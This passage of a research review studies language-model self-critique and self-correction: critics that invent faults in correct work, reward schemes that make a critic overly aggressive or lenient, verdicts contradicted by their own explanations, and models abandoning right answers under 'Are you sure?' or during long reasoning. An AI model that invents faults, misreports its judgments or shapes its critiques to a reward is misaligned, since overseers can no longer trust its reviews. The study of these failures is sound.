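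The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with programming. When it reported a problem, a contractor read the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar extent. CriticGPT's flags were therefore informative, but about three-quarters of them did not reveal a serious problem. Some of these presumably pointed to minor faults rather than invented ones.

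In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the reward more directly. They trained a small critic to comment on another model's answers to school mathematics problems, which the other model then revised. In one version of the reward, the critic earned 1 point when a wrong answer became right, 0.2 when a right answer stayed right and nothing when the final answer was wrong.

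It is possible to work out what this scheme encourages. Let *q* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *f* the probability that a flag leads to a wrong answer being fixed, and *b* the probability that a flag leads to a right answer being spoiled. Suppose also that the other model leaves an answer alone unless the critic flags it. Flagging then earns the critic more than passing when

*q*·*f* > 0.2·(1 − *q*)·*b*.

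If a flag is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, the critic gains by flagging any answer with more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. Xi and colleagues found that this critic became "aggressive". It got more wrong answers corrected but did not reduce the number of right answers spoiled.

Xi and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic whenever the final answer was right. Under the same assumptions, this raises the break-even probability from one in six to one in two, and higher still if right answers are easier to spoil than wrong ones are to fix. The critic became too lenient, protecting right answers but getting few wrong ones corrected. Every reward based on revisions made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. Its accuracy on both improved only when they rewarded it directly for the correct verdict.

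*ReCrit* (2026) describes a reward that protects correct work more strongly. A model that reconsiders a solution gains 1 point for correcting a wrong one, loses 1 for spoiling a right one, gains 0.6 for keeping a right one, and loses 0.1 for leaving a wrong one wrong. If corrections and spoiled answers are again equally likely, a change is worth making only when the chance of an error is above about 59%. This threshold differs from one in six only because the developers assign different values to the four outcomes.

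Rewarding verdicts doesn't necessarily stop a critic from inventing faults, as Shao and colleagues found with their critic of proofs.

### Whether the alarms are really false

Some of these alarms may come from fair readings of vague tasks. If a description doesn't say what a function should do with an empty list, a critic could reasonably reject a program that handles it in the standard way. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their reference programs may represent only one of several valid interpretations. The false-alarm rates partly fit this explanation. MBPP usually describes a task in a single sentence, while HumanEval usually adds examples. When asked only for a verdict, Claude rejected 58.5% of the correct programs on MBPP and 26.2% on HumanEval.

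Vague descriptions can't fully explain the rise from 26% to 73%, because GPT-4o judged the same programs against the same descriptions with every prompt. Vagueness could explain the rise only if the longer prompts made GPT-4o read the descriptions much more strictly. Even then, the stricter readings would be hard to call fair if GPT-4o dropped them whenever it only had to answer yes or no.

Jin and Chen also sorted the explanations for 4,190 false alarms by the main fault that the model claimed to have found:

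| Claimed fault | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing, often with no example of a failure | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the task does not contain | 14.1% |
| The program goes wrong at a boundary, for instance by stopping one item too early | 13.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the model has misread | 11.7% |
| Anything else, including style, speed and rounding | 12.8% |

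About a quarter of the claims were about requirements, and these are the most likely to include fair readings of the task. The largest group is harder to defend because its explanations often did not name an input for which the program gives the wrong result. A critic with a different but reasonable reading of the task should be able to name one. The same four kinds of claim were the most common for all five models. Complaints about style or efficiency were rare, so most of the claims were about malfunctions in programs that worked.

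These explanations may not reveal why a model rejected a program, since each model gave its verdict first. A second copy of GPT-4o checked whether explanations and verdicts agreed. It found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, and in 93% of them GPT-4o rejected a program and then explained why the program was correct. Gemini mostly did the reverse, accepting a program and then describing faults in it in 88% of its 147 contradictions.

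Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested the objection by having one author examine 50 of Ministral's flags on solutions that the ProcessBench experts had marked correct. The flag was wrong in 41 cases. In one of these, Ministral confirmed that five trees bearing six lemons each a year would produce 300 lemons in ten years, but flagged the step anyway because "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent". Eight flags were defensible, since a stricter reader might have objected to a missing justification. In the remaining case, the solution probably did contain an error that the experts had overlooked.

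The defensible flags were concentrated among Ministral's objections to a solution's logic. Seven of those 20 objections were defensible, compared with none of its 21 objections to arithmetic or algebra. Vagueness therefore seems to matter more when a critic judges whether an argument is complete than when it checks a calculation.

The audit covers one model, one wording and only mathematics, and nobody else checked the classifications. Ministral was by far the worst of the three critics. A better critic makes fewer crude mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining false alarms could be defensible, as with Sun's critic of research-level proofs. The audit does show that when a critic raises many false alarms, most of them can be plain mistakes.

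### Errors that models leave alone

Models can also be too reluctant to find fault, particularly with their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue. In a simple example, the model corrected "1 + 1 = 3" when it came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when it appeared in the model's own answer.

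Tsui calls the difference a "blind spot" and measures it as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text / accuracy after the same error in a user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 openly available non-reasoning models was 64.5%. It was 52.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better after their own errors than after a user's.

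The main tests used planted errors, and the result for natural errors is much weaker. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may not have known enough to recognise most of the mistakes they missed.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In typical collections of example answers, at least half the answers contain no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections of answers written by reasoning models, the median answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot of the 14 models by 89%.

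These results are compatible with frequent false alarms. Tsui's models were continuing an answer and had not been asked to check it, whereas GPT-3.5 in the yogurt problem was told to find problems with its work. A model can overlook mistakes while continuing an answer and still invent them when told to look for them. All of Tsui's main test items also contained an error, so the results cannot show whether "Wait" helps a model tell correct answers from wrong ones or just makes it more likely to object, even to correct answers.

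Some critics miss most errors even when reviewing is their whole task. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two models from 2024 and 2025, Pixtral Large and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, write peer reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR conference. Alharbi had inserted 145 errors, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results, into 55 of the papers. With an ordinary request for a review, the models detected 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%. The models also gave an average score of about 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4.

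The reviewers detected few errors, and when Alharbi gave them only the text of a paper, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen. The instruction to cross-check may have increased false alarms as well as detection, but Alharbi counted only the planted errors.

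## Correct answers lost in self-correction

According to the 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, much of the early work on having models critique and revise their answers assumed that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. Revision may fix a wrong first answer, but it can only preserve a correct one or make it wrong.

A model usually loses a right answer by wrongly flagging it as an error and then changing it, as in the yogurt problem. If a self-critic flagged 15% of right answers and the revision spoiled a third of those, 5% of all right answers would be lost. Many false alarms do no damage because the revision keeps the right answer. In Huang and colleagues' sheep problem, GPT-3.5 apologised for a mistake but then repeated the same calculations.

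A model can also lose a right answer without a false alarm, because the rewrite can introduce an error even when the critique accepts the answer. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of a model that controlled a simulated household robot and had put two pillows on a sofa, as instructed. Its critique correctly described the attempt as a success and recommended the same approach. On the second attempt, the model failed because it tried to pick up the second pillow without walking back to the armchair where the pillow was. Another model correctly gave "Lester" as the first name of a casino owner. Its critique accepted the answer but recommended fuller names in future, and the model then gave his full name, Lester Ben "Benny" Binion, instead of his first name.

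Models can also fix wrong answers without identifying them as wrong. Li (2026) found in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* that Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its wrong answers to school mathematics problems as wrong. When Li asked it to check and correct the same answers, it fixed 29% of them, apparently by solving the problems again.

### The break-even accuracy

The net effect of revision depends only on how many right answers the model keeps and how many wrong ones it fixes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, express this as a formula. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, CL the share of right answers that the model keeps and CS the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

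accuracy after revision = *a*·CL + (1 − *a*)·CS.

Revision helps if this is greater than *a*, which means that the answers gained must outnumber the answers lost:

(1 − *a*)·CS > *a*·(1 − CL).

Solving for *a* gives the condition

*a* < CS / (CS + 1 − CL).

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. Suppose a model keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 30% of its wrong ones. Its break-even accuracy is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. If it starts with 700 right answers out of 1,000, revision loses 35 and gains 90, so accuracy rises from 70% to 75.5%. If it starts with 950, revision loses about 48 and gains 15, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 92%. The model reviews equally well in both cases, but in the second it has more right answers to lose and only 50 wrong ones to fix.

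If CL and CS stayed the same from round to round, repeated revision would pull accuracy towards the break-even level from either side. The model that started at 95% would fall to about 90% after two rounds and eventually settle near 86%. In practice the rates change. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models up to five rounds of revision. On open-ended questions, the first round or two fixed many errors, but later rounds more often changed right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, the models kept most of their right answers but rarely fixed a wrong one.

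Yang and colleagues measured CL and CS for 11 models, prompting each to reconsider by asking the question again. The table shows results for five of these models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with the break-even accuracy calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | CL | CS | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 95.6% | 33.8% | 88% |
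| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84% |
| GLM-4 9B | 64.9% | 63.7% | 87.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% | 99% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have almost the same break-even accuracy. Revision helped GPT-3.5 Turbo because it started below that level and hurt GPT-4 Turbo because it started above it, even though GPT-4 Turbo kept a slightly larger share of its correct answers. Revision can also hurt a weak model. GLM-4 started with only 65% of its answers correct, but it fixed fewer wrong answers than it spoiled correct ones. Qwen2.5 changed very few answers, so revision had little effect on its accuracy.

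Asking for criticism raises CS and lowers CL, much like lowering a critic's threshold. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama 3 8B to look for errors, its CS on GSM8K rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but its CL fell from 91.7% to 77.7%. By the formula, revision with this prompt would have lowered accuracy from 71% to 69%, whereas repeating the question had raised it to 78%. A prompt encouraging confidence had the opposite effect, raising CL to 93.5% and lowering CS to 32.9%.

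Better models' remaining errors may also be harder to fix. In Li's test, DeepSeek's chat model answered 94% of the problems correctly but fixed only five of its 30 errors, or 17%. GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 29%. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so more of their errors come from misunderstanding the problem. If CL stayed at 95%, a fall in CS from 29% to 17% would lower the break-even accuracy from 85% to 77% while the model's own accuracy rose past it. The evidence for this is thin, because the confidence interval for DeepSeek's correction rate runs from 6% to 35% with only 30 errors, and the models classified their own errors.

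Li asked the models to revise only wrong answers, so the test could not detect right-to-wrong changes. A model that constantly changes its answers can do well on such a test. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on two sets of mathematics problems, some training methods made models correct themselves often without making them more accurate.

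### The 2023 results and the missing answer key

By 2023, several research groups had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments without one form of help the models had received. They used GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Each model had up to two rounds of review and revision. The table gives accuracy at the start, after one round and after two.

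| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7% | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8% | 26 → 25 → 25% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0% | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0% | 49 → 49 → 43% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0% | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5% | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5% | not tested |

No model finished more accurate than it started. Only GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of 1,319 mathematics questions (GSM8K) and 1,221 everyday-knowledge questions (CommonSenseQA). The other models answered 200 of each, so some of the drops are too small to mean much. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo finished with three fewer correct answers and GPT-4 with 13 fewer. The drops for Llama 2, and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, are far too large to be chance.

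A model can change many of its answers even when its accuracy changes little. After two rounds of self-correction on GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept 74.7% of its first answers. It changed about 330 answers and ended with about 16 fewer correct ones. Some changes replaced one wrong answer with another, but among the rest, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

GPT-3.5 changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this dataset often have some connection to the question. One question was what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person would result in. GPT-3.5 first answered "puncture wound", which was correct. When reviewing that answer, it wrote that fencing swords usually have blunt or protected tips, although the question specified a sharp one, and changed the answer to "competition".

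The earlier gains had depended on an answer key. In two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, the loop stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the key, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. CL and the break-even accuracy were therefore both 100%. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains by using the key in the same way. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key, but fell to 41.8% without it.

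In the first version of their paper, Huang and colleagues compared this with guessing. They replaced each revision with a random choice among the untried options, and again used the key to decide when to stop. Two rounds of guessing from GPT-3.5's first answers would reach 87.9% accuracy, nearly as high as the model's own revisions reached. Guessing from GPT-4's first answers would reach 91.0%, compared with 85.5% for revision. Four rounds would always reach 100%, since each question has only five options.

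Unclear initial prompts had inflated other gains from self-correction. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear. Only the later prompt for feedback, which asked what was missing, made this clear. With those prompts, revision raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision reduced this to 75.1%.

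These results do not establish that revision always hurts. Huang and colleagues chose their version of GPT-3.5 partly because an earlier version almost always judged its first answer correct, which would have left little effect to measure. The prompt's wording also mattered. GPT-4 Turbo lost only one answer in 200 on GSM8K when asked just to verify its answer and explain. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved on the same kind of problem when the prompt only repeated the question.

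### Wavering between yes and no

Zhang and colleagues tested later models, including some trained to reason at length, on 3,270 yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they told the model, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Each question had only two possible answers, so changing an answer always reversed whether it was correct. The share of right answers a model changes is therefore, in effect, its false-alarm rate as a self-critic, and the share of wrong answers it changes is its detection rate.

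| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6% | 78.7% | 13.2% | 40.7% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 79.2% | 11.3% | 29.0% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 7.9% | 23.1% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6% | 62.5% | 34.0% | 52.3% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 49.2% | 58.8% | 67.7% | 54% |

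All five models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. They still lost accuracy because they started with many more right answers than wrong ones. o1-preview fixed 41% of its wrong answers and lost only 13% of its right ones, but that 13% was a larger number of answers. Llama 3.1 8B could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with a d′ of about 0.2 compared with 0.7 for GPT-4o, and its accuracy fell to about 50%.

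In the household-robot task, OpenAI's o1-mini failed when revising 12 of its 13 initial successes, and GPT-4o failed when revising 36 of its 47. These failures are harder to attribute to false alarms, because each revision was a complete second attempt at a long task in which one misplaced command could cause failure.

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the request for ten rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81% of the yes-or-no questions. They also converted the internal state at each layer of three small Llama models into a provisional yes or no. This provisional answer switched 14.1% of the time during self-correction, compared with 8.3% during the first answer. In Llama 3 8B, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." produced very similar internal patterns. The average difference between them was 0.019, on a measure where 0 means identical, compared with 0.107 between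 "Are you sure?" and the original question. The neutral request therefore seems to have affected this model in much the same way as a denial.

The wording of the request seems to distract models from the question. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the conversation one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the probability of the model's answer. The request to think again tended to have the most influence when a model changed a right answer, and the original question when it kept one. To test this explanation, they repeated the question after the request. GPT-4o then lost 6.0% of its right answers instead of 11.3%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 23.1% instead of 34.0%. Llama 3.1 8B still lost 52.8%, so distraction by the prompt accounts for only a small part of its losses.

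Zhang and colleagues also tried a neutral prompt from Huang and colleagues, which told the model that its answer could be correct or incorrect and asked it to report any serious problems. With this prompt, some models lost fewer correct answers and others lost more. The share lost fell to 6.3% for GPT-4o but rose from 7.9% to 27.8% for DeepSeek-R1. All eight models tested with both prompts became less accurate with either one. The experiments ended in February 2025, and in a few informal trials a newer version of GPT-4o kept its answers more often.

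### Large gains on hard questions

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, using a benchmark called CorrectBench. They compared 11 self-correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven tests and averaged the results over several models. Some methods used only the model itself, while others added search engines or further training.

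Without outside help, results still differed greatly by method. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions that check its own draft, raised average accuracy on six of the seven tests. Self-Refine raised it on all six tests where the researchers tried it. RCI lowered it on four of seven. Reflexion without its usual external tools lowered it on five of six, including by 19 points on GSM8K. RCI and Reflexion are the two methods whose earlier success had relied on the answer key.

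Tie and colleagues also counted answers gained and lost on three of the harder tests, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review sets of right and wrong answers. With Chain-of-Verification, the model fixed 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones, so the break-even accuracy was about 84%. With RARR, a method that looks up evidence, it fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%, which raised the break-even accuracy to 91%. Outside evidence improved both rates, which changes of wording seldom do.

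The answers in this test came from several models, so the rates may not apply exactly to Claude's own work. If they did, Chain-of-Verification would have very different effects on the three tests:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first accuracy | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy after revision, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.3% | 8.1% | 31.6% | 51% |
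| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 8.0% | 36.0% | 82% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 88.3% | 6.7% | 52.1% | 88% |

The method would raise accuracy by almost 19 points on GPQA and by almost nothing on the other two benchmarks, although it changes right answers to wrong ones at about the same rate on all three. GPQA is the only benchmark where Claude starts far below its break-even accuracy.

Some of the GPQA gains may have come from fixing incomplete or wrongly formatted answers rather than from better reasoning. GPQA is normally a four-option test, so guessing should score about 25%, but the models' first answers averaged only 18.6%. On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning from the start raised average accuracy by 5.5 points, about as much as Chain-of-Verification's 5.8. Tie and colleagues also found that models already trained to reason gained little from a further round of correction.

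### Newer models and answers that are easy to check

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for self-correction. It tested recent models on logic puzzles, hard reasoning questions, expert-level questions and three word games, with no answer key or other outside help. Revision significantly improved the models' pooled results on every benchmark. Performance rose in 31 of the 35 individual comparisons between first and revised answers.

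The logic puzzles were Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. Each gives a list of conditions, such as "*x* is true or *y* is false", and the model must find values for the variables that satisfy all of them. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. It turned right answers wrong on at most 2.1% of the puzzles for any model, compared with up to 13.25% of the reasoning questions, which came from a collection called BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH).

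Stav and colleagues give these figures as shares of all items, as does *Refining Over Resampling* (2026). This understates the danger to right answers when a model has few of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 140 of the 400 multiple-choice BBEH questions right (35.0%). It lost 53 of those, which is 13.25% of all the questions but 38% of its right answers. It also fixed 51 wrong answers, so its accuracy fell only to 34.5%. The table gives the share of initially right answers that each model lost.

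| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 24% | 38% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5% | 7% | 8% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25% | 23% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 or 2.5) | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 27% |

All five models became more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, despite the large losses in the last column. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 17 of its 22 right answers but corrected 22 wrong ones. Its initial accuracy was only 11%, so many of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a second guess would easily undo. After revision it was right on 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and on 12% of the rest, so most of the answers it lost may not have reflected much knowledge.

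Gemini Pro's results on the multiple-choice BBEH questions are harder to attribute to luck, since the model started with an accuracy of 84%. It lost 3% of its right answers and fixed 25% of its wrong ones. The break-even accuracy at those rates is about 88%, so revision could help only a little, and accuracy rose by one point.

An easy way to check answers can protect correct ones during both critique and revision. Finding a solution to a SAT puzzle may require trying many combinations, but checking one only requires going through the conditions in turn. To reject a solution, a self-critic should be able to name a condition that it violates. A correct solution violates none, so a false alarm is easy to disprove. If the model raises one anyway, it can check its replacement answer the same way before abandoning the original. A question such as which film somebody would enjoy has no similar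 check. A model can nearly always find an argument for a different film, and it has no procedure for establishing that its first choice was right.

Stav and colleagues looked for this pattern across the 23 kinds of task in BBEH. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easily answers to each task could be checked and how much reasoning the task required. Revision helped more on tasks whose answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65) and on tasks that required more reasoning (0.54). It raised scores by 10.1 points on counting objects and 7.9 on sorting words, but lowered them by 4.3 on recommending films and 3.4 on recognising sarcasm.

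The correlations between checkability and gains had exceptions. Logic-grid puzzles gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a below-average score for checkability. Bracket completion scored highest for checkability but gained only 3.1 points. The correlations are also with net gains, which reflect both wrong answers fixed and right answers kept. The direct evidence that checkability prevents right-to-wrong changes comes almost entirely from SAT.

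Part of the improvement on SAT may also have come from the instructions. The first prompt asked for values that satisfied every condition, while the second told the model to check the conditions one by one. Stav and colleagues made sure that the second prompt contained no new facts about the task, but they did not test whether the same checklist would have improved the first answers. They also did not compare revision with a majority vote among several independent answers. Huang and colleagues had found that a majority vote among nine GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2% on GSM8K, while a debate between copies of the model scored 83.0% using the same number of responses.

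### Replacing a clue that worked

Codenames, one of the word games, has no single right answer. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on the table and away from others. Stav and colleagues had each model propose a clue and then decide whether to keep it. A clue earned one point for each target word the partner picked and lost one for each wrong pick.

Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It seems to have treated the invitation to reconsider as an instruction to change the clue. This near-constant revision was specific to this game, since it revised only 2.1% of its moves in Hangman and 30.3% in Wordle.

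Frequent changes don't always lower scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its Codenames clues, and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29. Gemini Pro replaced 38% and improved from 1.89 to 2.07. Stav and colleagues suggest treating an unusually high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs adjusting. A developer can measure that rate without knowing which clues were good, so it is useful for tasks that have no answer key.

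## Correct answers abandoned during reasoning or under challenge

When critique and revision are separate steps, a model can abandon a correct answer between one draft and the next. A reasoning model can also abandon one before it answers, because it questions its own steps as it works, or afterwards, if a user or another model objects.

### Forcing an answer partway through

A chain of reasoning can run to hundreds of steps without stating a provisional answer, so researchers often can't tell from the text when the model first had the right one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) addressed this by forcing an answer at every step. They let a model finish its reasoning, then split the text into steps at its line breaks. They took the chain up to each step, from no reasoning to the complete chain, and added a sentence in the model's own voice, "Oh, I suddenly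 got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the opening of a final answer for the model to complete. A small second model extracted each answer, and the researchers compared it with the answer key.

Caldarella and colleagues call it harmful overthinking when at least one prefix of a model's reasoning chain produces the right answer but the complete chain ends in a wrong one. If the complete chain ends in the right answer, the extra steps only waste time. The rate of harmful overthinking is a share of all the questions in a test, so adding it to the model's final accuracy gives the accuracy the model would have had if it had always stopped at its first right answer. Qwen3, for example, answered 55.8% of the GPQA science questions correctly and showed harmful overthinking on 22.1%, so stopping this way would have raised its accuracy to 77.9%.

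The table gives results for two text-only models. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school pupils. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of questions lost among those where some prefix produced the right answer.

| Model and test | Final accuracy | Harmful overthinking | Share of reached answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 28% |
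| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 24% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 36% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 46% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so those figures are rough. Most of the study concerned five models that reason about images and text. Their rates ranged from 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on questions about diagrams to 23.3% for R1-VL on a hard set of illustrated math problems.

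One of these models, asked what would happen in a food web if the gulls disappeared, first answered correctly that the krill would decrease. After more reasoning it changed its answer to herring, although it explained that herring would increase. Another model correctly counted six bricks, then decided that two were missing on the right and answered five. The researchers had a larger model classify the mistakes in 4,842 such cases. Most were logical errors or misreadings of the picture, and arithmetic was not the main cause for any combination of model and test.

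### What the forced answers can and cannot establish

Stopping a model at its first right answer requires the answer key, so the accuracy gained by perfect stopping is out of reach in practice, like the gains in the early self-correction experiments that used a key to end the loop. Caldarella and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no key, which stops the chain once the forced answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. A five-step rule shortened the average chain from 17.2 steps to 8.9 but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. A two-step rule shortened the average to 5.1 steps and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. The rule stops on a stable answer whether it is right or wrong, so it can cut off reasoning that was about to fix a mistake.

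The reported rate of harmful overthinking rose too, from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule and 14.1% with the two-step rule. These increases are hard to interpret because the figures probably don't all describe the same chains. Accuracy plus harmful overthinking should equal the share of questions on which some prefix of the chain was right, and shortening a chain cannot increase that share. Yet the sum rose from 76.6% to 82.7% under the five-step rule. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that stopping early doesn't solve the problem.

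Some of the early right answers may also have been lucky guesses, since a long chain gives the method many chances to find one. A model that guessed at random at five points on a four-option question would hit the right option at least once 76% of the time if the guesses were independent. Real prefixes overlap, so their answers are far from independent, but Qwen3's chains on GPQA averaged about 125 steps.

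Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should cause more harmful overthinking on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are more likely. They found the opposite, with rates of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on free-form ones. This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind luck can explain very little there. But the two formats contain different questions. Also, a model considering several candidate answers may give the right one when forced to answer, without having a good reason to prefer it, and losing that answer is different from abandoning a solution.

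In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) search the chain for answers the model states explicitly, for instance by writing "the answer is" or putting a result in a box. A chain shows answer drift if one of these stated answers was right and the last one was wrong. This definition excludes answers the model gave only because it was made to stop, but it also misses right answers the model reached without stating them.

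### Explicit doubt and mere drift

When a model changes a right answer to a wrong one during reasoning, it may have raised a false alarm about its correct work, or it may have made a new mistake. To find out which was more common, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (*When More Thinking Hurts*, 2026) read 80 such changes by DeepSeek-R1-32B on competition mathematics problems.

Researchers ran a model with limits on its reasoning from 500 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and recorded its answer at each limit. If the model tried to finish early, they added "Wait" to keep it going. In 54 of 80 cases (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it.

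In one of these cases, a counting problem, the model used a standard counting argument to reach the correct answer, 220, within 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had decided to double-check with a different approach. It wrote that it might have overcounted, rechecked the boundary cases and lowered its answer to 198. The original count contained no such error, so the model's doubt about overcounting was a false alarm.

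The other 26 cases are better described as drift. In 16 of them, the model tried a second valid method and made a mistake carrying it out. For example, it solved a number theory problem with modular arithmetic, then tried the Chinese remainder theorem and made an arithmetic error, without having claimed that anything was wrong with the first solution. In the remaining 10, the reasoning became repetitive and the answer changed for no clear reason. Teaching the model to question its objections might save many of the 54 answers, but it would do little for these 10, because the model raised no objections in them.

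The researchers sampled only changes from right to wrong, so the 67.5% is not a false-alarm rate. It leaves out every time the model reconsidered and kept a right answer or corrected a wrong one. Adding "Wait" must also have prompted some of the doubt. Zhou and colleagues therefore examined 312 chains that had passed 8,000 tokens without any prompting, and 71% of them contained at least one explicit reconsideration. Those chains were less accurate than the others, though harder problems would produce both more doubt and more errors.

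Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing chains of similar length. The wrong ones still contained more repeated calculations and more remarks about contradictions. Problems that produce chains of the same length can still differ in difficulty, so the comparison does not establish that the doubts caused the errors.

Zhou and colleagues also claim that very long reasoning lowers accuracy overall, but their evidence is weak. The model's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% at 16,000. On 60 problems, that drop is about half a problem. Their counts of individual changes also conflict with the accuracy figures, because right-to-wrong changes outnumber wrong-to-right ones from 7,000 tokens onwards, even though accuracy was still rising at that point.

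### Most checks confirm the answer

Reasoning models often check their work, and most of these checks find nothing wrong. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps in mathematical reasoning by four openly available models. Often, a third or more of the steps were reflections, in which a model commented on its own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of these reflections rechecked an earlier result, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed it. All four models reflected most often on MATH500, which is easier than the study's AIME problems, so they weren't concentrating their checks where errors were most likely.

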